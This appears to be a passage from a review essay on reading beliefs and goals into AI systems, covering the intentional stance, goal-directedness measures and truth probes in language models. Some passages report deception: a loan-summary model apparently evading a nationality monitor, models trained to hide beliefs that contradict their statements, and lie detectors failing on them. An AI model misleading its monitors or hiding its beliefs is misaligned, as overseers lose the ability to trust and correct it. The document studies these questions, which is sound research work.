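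These totals include which predictions failed, but not what the program played instead. If there are thirty legal moves in each position, identifying the actual move takes nearly five more bits for each failure. Over 1,000 moves, A then takes about 729 bits and B about 1,015, and A becomes shorter than B much earlier, at about 329 moves. Listing every move without any interpretation would take about 4,907 bits, so both interpretations describe real patterns by Dennett's standard, whichever is shorter.

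The calculation barely counts against the mirror-image interpretation, in which the program wants to lose, because that interpretation takes only a few more bits to state. The result also depends on the language of the descriptions, since "It wants to win" is a short description only if the reader already knows the rules of chess.

Errors may also matter in ways that bits do not measure. In one of Dennett's examples, Brown and Jones both interpret Ella, and only Brown predicts that she will kill herself. If she does, Jones can treat this as one of his expected errors, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett argued that the two might still predict her equally well in the long run, and that there might then be no deeper fact about which beliefs she has. But a doctor who had to choose between Brown and Jones would be unlikely to consider failing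 to predict a suicide no worse than getting a dinner order wrong.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use Bayes' rule to choose between stances. They describe a device by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is easier to describe as an agent, because the goal of winning at Go is simpler to state than the huge list of numbers that makes up its mechanical description. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way.

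The observer sees a series of inputs *x* and outputs *y*. The device hypothesis is a mixture of many possible input-output rules. Each rule *d* gives the outputs some probability, and has a weight *w*(*d*) that represents how plausible it was beforehand:

*M*(device) = sum over all rules *d* of *w*(*d*) × *P*(*y* given *x* and *d*).

The agent hypothesis is a mixture of the same kind over goals:

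*M*(agent) = sum over all goals *u* of *w*(*u*) × *P*(*y* given *x* and *u*).

To find the probability of *y* given a goal, Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best actions for that goal most of the time, and some other action with probability ε. They average over every value of ε, so the observer doesn't have to know how competent the agent is. Both hypotheses start with a probability of 1/2, which gives

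*P*(agent given *x* and *y*) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device)).

The weights serve the same purpose as description length. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a rule a weight of 2^−*L* if its description has *L* bits, so each extra bit halves the rule's starting probability.

They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves, which allows about 10^14 deterministic devices. An agent has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of each path's probability under each hypothesis, so a lower number means a better explanation.

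| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
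| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

For the path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The long route to the blue balloon also looks like an agent's, because a simple device would be unlikely to reach a balloon in such a difficult place.

For random movement, guessing among four equally likely moves would give a loss of 1.386 per step, or 138.6 for the whole path. Both explanations do slightly worse than this, so neither captures a pattern in Dennett's sense. The 0.92 means only that the device hypothesis predicts the path less badly than the other explanation does.

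The other results depend on which hypotheses the observer includes. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues allowed an agent to switch goals partway through. Without that allowance, the agent explanation scores 92.14, worse than the device explanation, and the triangle looks like a device. They also admit that one might want to say the triangle in the fourth path "wants to avoid walls", a goal that was not among the four they included. The agents in these experiments know the whole maze, so the tests compare goals and don't examine what the triangle believes. The general theory does allow an agent to be uncertain about its surroundings and learn.

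### Later measures of goals

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better one can predict it by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. A random guess gives each move a log probability of ln(1/2) = −0.69. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants the cheese but is imperfect at getting it has an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible.

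MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores zero for a goal that its actions cannot affect. They also tested the measure in a small grid where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they made the goal easier by enlarging the target from one square to four, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

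A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts doing as badly as possible at a goal the same as doing as well as possible. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The score also depends on what the observer chooses to measure. Every deterministic system gets the maximum score if its goal can be to take exactly the actions it takes, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against scoring a language model on the text it writes.

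*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) objects that nothing settles how detailed a goal should be. A tennis player might want just to win, or to win by a certain margin or within a certain time. Description length provides part of an answer. If the margin doesn't help to predict any shots, mentioning it adds bits without saving any. If it helps a little, it is worth including only when there are enough shots to predict, as with the chess program's opinion about knights.

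A more recent study found that a language model makes errors of the kind Brown would notice. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes towards a goal square. In some mazes it needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, 97.2 per cent of the model's moves were still the best ones for reaching the goal. But it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The interpretation that the model wants to reach the goal is short and has few errors. Adding that it is also drawn to keys explains some of the errors that remain.

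### Sixteen questions about one case

These tests are all for goals, but Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for beliefs by checking whether a single credence could predict many different answers from the same language model. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments. In Werewolf, the model read what one player knew and had to judge whether another player was secretly the werewolf. They asked sixteen questions about each case, three for the probability in different formats and thirteen for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out.

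Their statistical model assigns each case one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's credence. For each yes-or-no decision, they assume that

logit *P*(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and β is positive. The language model must therefore say yes more often as its credence rises. Once *z* is fixed, the sixteen answers must also be independent of one another, so the credence has to account for everything that connects them. For each new case, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

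This worked well for the most capable language models. When these models compared two cases, the predictions usually ranked the cases in the right order, with scores of 0.8 to 0.95, where chance would give 0.5. Scores were much lower for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions, so there was no sign that a more complicated interpretation would be worth the added complexity.

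Smolin and Wilder also tested predictions about new kinds of question. They framed the same decision in three ways: act if the probability is above 33 per cent, act on the assumption that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or accept a bet at odds of 2 to 1. They fitted their statistical model to two framings in two subjects, then predicted decisions in the third framing and the third subject. The predictions remained highly accurate for the strongest models. Weaker models treated the three framings differently, and often accepted the bet only at a higher credence.

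A credence belongs partly to the conversation and partly to the trained model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and give probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in those probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case.

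The prompts specified what the models should aim for, so this test partly avoids the problem of working out beliefs and desires together. But a simple program that calculated one risk score and compared it with each threshold would pass perfectly. Dennett could accept this, since he was willing to ascribe a few beliefs to a thermostat. For someone who thinks belief requires more than this, the results do not show belief, as Smolin and Wilder say themselves.

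### Does a lower level always predict better?

If the most predictive description of a system shows what it is really like, it seems we should stop attributing beliefs and describe neurons or circuits instead. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects something like this to happen. He accepts that people predict one another very well by ascribing beliefs, but thinks neuroscience will find a pattern that predicts so much better that everyone will switch to it.

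Dennett grants that physical predictions are more accurate than design-stance predictions, which are in turn more accurate than intentional ones. He replies that the added accuracy usually requires far too much computation. A lower level is bound to explain some of what the intentional stance treats as noise, since a complete description of the neurons would leave nothing out. But that description, like the list of 900 dots, would be complete and inefficient. Scientists likewise accept less accuracy for easier calculation when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday problems. Dennett says that a better general system than the intentional stance is possible, and he offers to discuss odds with anyone who wants to bet on it.

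This reply changes the criterion from predictive accuracy alone to a balance between accuracy and the resources an interpretation requires, and there is no agreed way to compare the two. Orseau and colleagues ran into this problem in their general theory. If the device mixture includes every possible program, it includes one that simulates agents. Describing an agent as a device then never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits, however complicated the agent is. They suggest also penalizing devices for computing time. But their scheme doesn't penalize an agent's planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they propose to compensate by giving goals lower weights. Whether a system counts as an agent can therefore depend on how the observer chooses to penalize computation.

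### Predictions in new conditions

An interpretation can fit everything a system has done so far and then fail when conditions change. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs to go out, or it may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Both explanations predict the whining, but they predict different behaviour if the owner is plainly sceptical, because a dog that cares what its owner believes should then try something else.

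The same question arises for a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been planning to mislead the monitor, or it may only have had a reflex to criticise some nationalities. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the prompt in ways that should alter the model's beliefs, then checking whether its actions change to match.

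MacDermott and colleagues admit that their score has this weakness. It measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations that the system actually meets. Two systems that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move may take them to different parts of the environment. Arghal and colleagues also cite a proof by Bellot and others that there are strict limits on what anyone can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour when conditions change.

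Dennett thought that the intentional stance breaks down when people are exhausted or deceive themselves, much as the design stance cannot predict what an alarm clock will do when someone fills it with liquid helium. In such cases there may be no fact about exactly what the people believe. The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies this to AI systems, where a much less extreme change in conditions can make the stance fail.

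Still, "voluminously" has to mean more than a large number of similar predictions. A thousand more whines at the same door would not help choose between the two explanations of the dog. Smolin and Wilder's predictions about a new framing in a new subject are better evidence for an interpretation than the same number of correct predictions about familiar questions. Arghal and colleagues also provide better evidence by rotating or reflecting a maze and finding no significant change in the model's performance.

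### Whose predictions count?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures like these are not objective, because they only show how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett's examples give this some support. Other creatures might easily see patterns that people cannot. An expert chess player remembers a real position at a glance but does much worse with randomly placed pieces. What counts as noise also depends on a person's purpose. Someone who wants an exact copy of frame A needs to know where every wrong dot is, but for someone who only wants to know that it is a bar code with 25 per cent noise, A and C are the same.

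Dennett answers that the observer chooses which pattern to use, but does not determine whether it predicts successfully. He contrasts the intentional stance with astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. People have become rich by selling those patterns to others, he says, but never by betting on them. He used this contrast against the philosopher Richard Rorty, who he thought could not explain the difference between a predictive method that works and one that is merely popular.

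Both sides can be right about different questions. In the chess example, arithmetic shows that interpretation A takes fewer bits in total after 767 moves, and Rajcic and Søgaard have no reason to deny this. But the arithmetic doesn't determine how many moves anyone needs to predict, which errors matter most, or how to weigh bits against computing time. A claim that one interpretation is the most predictive is incomplete until someone specifies these things.

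Another objection is that behaviour cannot establish what produces it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that if behaviour is the only evidence of agency, then performing like an agent becomes the same as being one, even when the underlying processes are quite different. Dennett made similar-looking bars with a second process, which sharpened blurred clusters of dots step by step. Close inspection could tell the results apart, but he thought it could still be rational to ignore the difference and call both a bar code. In his view, a pattern that predicts someone's behaviour well does not prove that the brain contains a matching pattern.

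Dennett did think that enough behaviour constrains what is inside a system. A simple thermostat could also control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about temperature at all. As engineers give it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would work in fewer other settings and could be interpreted in fewer ways. Dennett borrowed McCarthy's comparison with coded messages, which are less likely to have two systematically unrelated solutions the longer they are. This is a good reason to expect strange interpretations of a complex system to fail, but it doesn't apply to a mirror-image interpretation, which is systematically related to the original.

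## Looking for beliefs in a network's internal states

Successful predictions of a neural network's behaviour can't rule out every rival interpretation, but anyone who has the network's weights can also examine what happens inside it. They can record every activation, change any of them, and run the same input again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that interpreters of language models should look at these internal states because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work on the models. For example, an economist can find out whether someone thinks *P* is more likely than *Q* by offering a choice between a dollar if *P* is true and a dollar if *Q* is true, but a language model can't collect the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would want it.

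On their proposal, a model has something like a belief if it internally marks a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the mark to work out what to write. They think whether any model does this is an open question. But they reject the argument that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next token. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, and humans came to track the truth about some things because doing so helped them leave descendants.

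Researchers also have a practical reason to look at a network's internal states. A company might use a model to interview job candidates and recommend whom to hire. The model could rely on a candidate's race but give quite different reasons, and nobody could discover this just by reading them.

### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations. To train a truth probe, a researcher collects sentences with known truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and feeds them to the language model. For each sentence, the researcher records the activations at one layer, meaning one stage of the computation, usually at the last token, where the model can combine information from the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 32 layers, this gives a list *h* of 4,096 numbers, which is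 the probe's only input.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

*P*(true) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*).

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until true sentences get high probabilities and false ones low. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a sentence's probability depends only on how far along that direction its activations lie.

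A probe has enough weights to fit almost any labels. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on 1,116 sentences about cities. The probes had 4,096 activations for each sentence, so some choice of weights would fit those sentences even if the labels were random. Researchers therefore test probes on sentences not used in training. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that scores every false sentence above every true one gets 0.

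A high score shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the labels. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) notes several limits of probing. Correlations are easy to find, so the model may not use the information. Training a probe also requires knowing which sentences are true, which is easy in an artificial world but much harder in realistic cases. And belief is only one attitude among many, since someone can suppose that it is raining, to work out whether a match would go ahead, without believing it. Chalmers doubts that probes extend easily to attitudes such as goals, because researchers would need independent information about what the goals are.

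### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the beliefs a probe reads off are mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. People ascribe beliefs to a model partly to explain why it succeeds, and mostly false beliefs would not explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this standard to the principle of charity, which tells an interpreter to assign mostly true or reasonable beliefs. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but it is harder to say what a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet than to check whether a sentence is true. Researchers can apply the standard only to settled questions, so they can't use "Humans have free will" as a test sentence,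 although people would like to know whether a model believes it. On settled questions, many other properties coincide with truth.

Coherence requires that beliefs roughly obey logic and the laws of probability, and that sentences with the same meaning get the same answer. If a probe gives different readings for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", it is responding to the wording. A method that works on two sentences must also work on the sentence that joins them with "and". Without coherence, we couldn't say that the model has a single view of the world. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, they can check whether the probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd add up to one. But a coherent reading may not capture the model's own beliefs, because other things, such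 as other people's beliefs, are also coherent.

A representation is uniform if the same decoding method works across different subjects. This is a practical requirement, since the point of a probe is to read beliefs on questions whose answers nobody knows. A model might track the truth in a different way for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein say that it would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. Uniformity alone can't be enough for belief, because a model might represent what most people think in the same way on every subject.

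The last standard, use, is that the model relies on the representation as one relies on a belief. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain, and pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the supposed truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is some evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. But the effect of a belief also depends on the model's aims, since the same belief leads an honest speaker and a liar to say different things. Other internal states, such as a representation of whether a sentence's subject is plural, also affect the output, so influence alone doesn't make something a belief.

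### What happened when researchers added "not"

Most of the experiments behind these standards date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now old. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, on claims such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes did well on new sentences of the same kind. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation, and tried the method on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method. It stayed low even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

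Probes that fail in this way have learned to detect something other than truth that correlates with it in affirmative sentences. Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest in *The Geometry of Truth* that this could be close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so a probe that detects association will classify both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" as true.

### Searching for consistent answers without labels

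Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They worried that a model trained on human judgements might learn to repeat human errors, and hoped to find what the model knew by looking for answers that were consistent. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training then minimises the average over all questions of

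[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. With this term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything. The right-hand term prevents this because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" versions from the activations of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the probe would not simply detect the last word.

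Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method answered 71.2 per cent correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Another test put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model, UnifiedQA, imitated the errors, and its accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the method's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The model seemed to have knowledge that it was not expressing.

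However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain the letter *k*, satisfies the formula perfectly. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the others, and suppose a probe sets *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The left-hand term becomes [*h* − *h*]², which is zero. One of the two probabilities is always zero, so the other term is zero too. The formula also doesn't distinguish true from false, since swapping them in a perfectly consistent probe leaves its value unchanged. Burns and colleagues therefore had to choose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

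The proof shows that such probes are possible, and Farquhar and colleagues then found them in practice. They had the model Chinchilla-70B classify film reviews as positive or negative, after randomly adding "Banana" to the end of half the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The method now did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, had instead learned to sort banana reviews from shed reviews with perfect accuracy.

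In another version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and gave her opinion of each one. The probes then predicted her opinion. In a third experiment, the prompt said that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt never gave her answer to the question, but almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given about a company. Farquhar and colleagues interpreted these results cautiously, noting, for instance, that when the prompt states Alice's opinion, a probe might only be detecting whether the word "positive" appears twice.

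Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter consistency tests would solve the problem. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, famous people and the superstitious, and each of these sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own. They expect there to be many such sets, whereas Burns had suggested there would be few enough for researchers to list them and pick out the model's. Probes trained with labels did well in all their experiments, but a label records what people think is true, and they know of no well-defined way to obtain labels for what the model knows.

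### One direction of truth or two?

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on labelled sentences and tested whether a probe trained on one kind of sentence worked on others. They wrote simple, uncontroversial sentences about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers, and negated some of them. In the larger Llama-2 models, the internal states for true and false sentences formed separate clusters. They also checked that the clusters did not just reflect how likely the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. For negated sentences about Spanish words, probability and truth had a correlation of −0.89, so a probe that followed probability would have got most of them wrong.

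Marks and Tegmark's results on uniformity were mixed and varied with model size. In the model with 13 billion parameters, true and false sentences of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "*x* is smaller than *y*". In the model with 70 billion, both kinds separated in the same direction. They infer that larger models represent more abstract properties. They also tested use by changing activations along the direction they had found, and could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The most effective direction came from a simple method, subtracting the average activations for false sentences from the average for true ones.

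In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed that there are two directions, which would explain the trouble with negation. In their account, the activations for a statement are approximately

*a* = μ + τ*t*(G) + τ*p t*(P),

where μ is the average for statements of that kind, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction *t*(G) separates true from false in either case. The polarity direction *t*(P) also separates them, but it reverses when the statement contains "not".

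A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two directions apart, so in the simplest case it learns their sum. On a negated statement, its score is then proportional to

τ × (|*t*(G)|² − |*t*(P)|²).

If the directions are equally long, the score is zero whether the statement is true or false, so the probe can't distinguish the two cases. If *t*(P) is longer, the probe misclassifies every negated statement.

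Poulis and colleagues found both regimes in a single model. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the same probe also worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the pair of directions as a stage in the model's computation.

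They also found that a probe trained on statements about one city worked on negations and on two facts joined by "and", but did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the information was present but in a different direction. Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the direction for simple facts. In many layers, the new direction was nearly perpendicular to the original.

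These models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the harder sentences were also longer, so the limits may not apply to much larger models. Herrmann and Levinstein would still count such a model as having a uniform representation if researchers learned where to look, for example at later layers for more complicated sentences. The researchers would then need a rule for choosing the layer and direction that didn't depend on already knowing the answers.

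### "True" and "widely believed"

Even a probe that handles negation and works on every subject may be detecting something other than what the model takes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein list properties that fit the labels as well as "true" does, such as "true and easy to verify online", "true and believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers can use common misconceptions to separate truth from popular opinion, because they know the misconceptions are false. But to separate truth from their own opinions, the people who wrote the labels would have to include sentences they are wrong about, and they don't know which those are.

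One way around this problem is to change what a model has learned and check whether the reading changes too. *Social Priors* (2026) describes 15 versions of the model Qwen3-32B, further trained on texts giving different accounts of the world. The researchers had found Bürger's general direction in the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish words. Without adjustment, it still separated ordinary true and false statements in all 15 versions, with a median AUROC of 0.96. They then tested claims from the account each model had learned, and from three others that it should reject. In all 12 cases they could test, negating the claims lowered scores for the model's own account and raised scores for the others.

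Experts' opinions about these claims were the same for every version, so they can't explain why the readings differed. This is good evidence that the direction tracks something the model has learned. That could still be what its training texts said rather than what is true, and for a model whose only access to the world is text, it may be hard to find a case where the two differ. The probe is also less reliable than its AUROC suggests. At a threshold that let through only 1 per cent of false statements, it typically recognised only half of the true ones.

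### Networks whose ideal credences are known

Researchers don't have to guess the right labels if they design the process that generates the network's training data. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks of the same type as language models on strings from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between states that an observer can't see, and produces a symbol at each move. Their simplest example produces a 0, then a 1, then either a 0 or a 1 at random, and repeats. An observer who starts reading partway through must work out where in the cycle the process is.

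Bayes' rule gives the ideal credences. The list η contains the credence in each hidden state, and the matrix *T*(*x*) contains the probabilities of producing symbol *x* while moving from one state to another. After seeing *x*, the new credences are η*T*(*x*) divided by the sum of its entries. The table shows the results for three strings.

| Digits seen so far | Credence that a 0 is due | Credence that a 1 is due | Credence that a random digit is due | Probability that the next digit is 1 |
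|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Observers in these three positions make the same prediction about the next digit but have different beliefs about the process. Only the observer who has seen 0 and then 1 knows that the digit after next will be 0.

Shai and colleagues calculated the ideal credences for every input and used linear regression to look for them in the network's activations. Their main test used a process with three hidden states. When its ideal credences are plotted as points in a triangle, they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The regression found a two-dimensional slice of the network's 64 activations that closely reproduced this pattern. To check whether the regression could produce the pattern whatever the activations were, they shuffled the credences among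 the inputs and refitted it, and every point landed at the centre. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest.

Another process produced two random digits and then a digit that depended on whether those two were the same. It has 36 possible sets of ideal credences, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next digit, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between the ideal credences explained 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them (an *R*² of 0.95), while distances between next-digit predictions explained only 31 per cent. The researchers could find these credences only by combining activations from all the layers, so a probe of the last layer alone would have missed them.

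These experiments compare whole sets of credences with the correct ones instead of using labels of "true" and "false". But they cover only tiny networks and processes that the researchers wrote themselves, and regression can find credences in a network without showing that the network uses them. Nobody can write down the hidden process behind ordinary text. If the result carries over to language models anyway, they should represent whatever hidden facts help predict the next word, including who is speaking and what that person believes.

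### When the model plays Darwin

In a language model, the possible believers include the trained model and the character it is playing, and a probe might track the beliefs of either. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five typical people from the same periods. They compared false statements the character would have accepted with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They set their scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

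When prompted to be one of these people, Llama 3.3 70B gave the right name, birthplace and occupation every time. But the truth probe's readings hardly changed, and it still placed Darwin's false beliefs near the other falsehoods, though slightly less firmly. Further training on 300 answers in character changed the readings little more. Two other kinds of training had a larger effect on them. In one, the researchers wrote a short account of the character's outlook and trained the model both to follow it and to describe itself in that character. The other was training on harmful advice, which produces a broadly malicious character, much as training on insecure code does.

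They also tested behaviour by having the model output a false claim, replying that many experts disagree, and recording whether it maintained the claim. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would use it to reach its answers.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score for false claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
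|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Unlike the others, the claims in the last row include denials of historical atrocities, which had the largest rise in probe score. Allowing for that difference, the probe and the behaviour mostly agree. Lightly trained models often withdrew a claim while still speaking as Darwin. Probe scores also weakly predicted which individual claims a model would defend. Models defended about 7 per cent of claims with low scores and 27 per cent of those with high scores. So in the lightly trained models, the probe follows the trained model's view and not the character's. After deeper training the two are harder to separate, and Sturgeon and colleagues think the model's own picture of the world has begun to change.

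In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on the model's activations at the answers to yes-or-no questions, then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer everything wrongly. The probe now scored the false answers as true. It had apparently learned to detect the answer the context called for, which is usually the true one but wasn't on opposite day. So they trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, which forced it to rely on something that stayed fixed when the expected answer changed.

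This improved probe also reversed during conversations. In one script, the model began by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. By then, the probe scored false answers about chakras above true ones, while questions about general science were almost unaffected. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. The correct answers to questions about a model's consciousness are disputed, so the chakra script is the better evidence. Gemma had not written either conversation; the researchers replayed the scripts as though it had. The readings also reversed when they replayed a published conversation about a model's consciousness. They saw similar changes when they gave Gemma nearly the same user messages and let it write its own replies.

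The readings hardly changed after the model had written a science-fiction story about people living inside the sun. So false statements in the text are not enough to reverse the probe's readings, and it seems to matter that the model has been speaking as someone who accepts them. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as reflecting the role the model is playing, not a change in what it believes. If they are right, their probe tracked the character's views on the subject of the conversation, while Sturgeon and colleagues' probe continued to track the trained model's views.

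The disagreement more likely comes from what the prompts asserted than from where the statements were read. The Darwin prompt described a person without asserting that the aether exists, while the chakra script had the model assert the very kind of claim that the probe then tested. Sturgeon and colleagues read most statements in the user's half of the conversation, but they got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's half. The studies also used different models, and Lampinen and colleagues found little change in the smallest Gemma model. Until someone varies these factors separately, researchers will need further evidence about the conversation to tell whose belief a truth probe is reading.

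That makes it difficult to use probes to catch a model lying, which was much of the reason for building them. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes. In tests on 31 models of very different sizes, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and checked that those beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and affected their behaviour on new tasks. Both probes did much worse on these models. A detector that used the models' written reasoning remained fairly accurate, at 82 per cent with lies and honest answers weighted equally, but it had an advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that appeared there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

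### Believing and accepting

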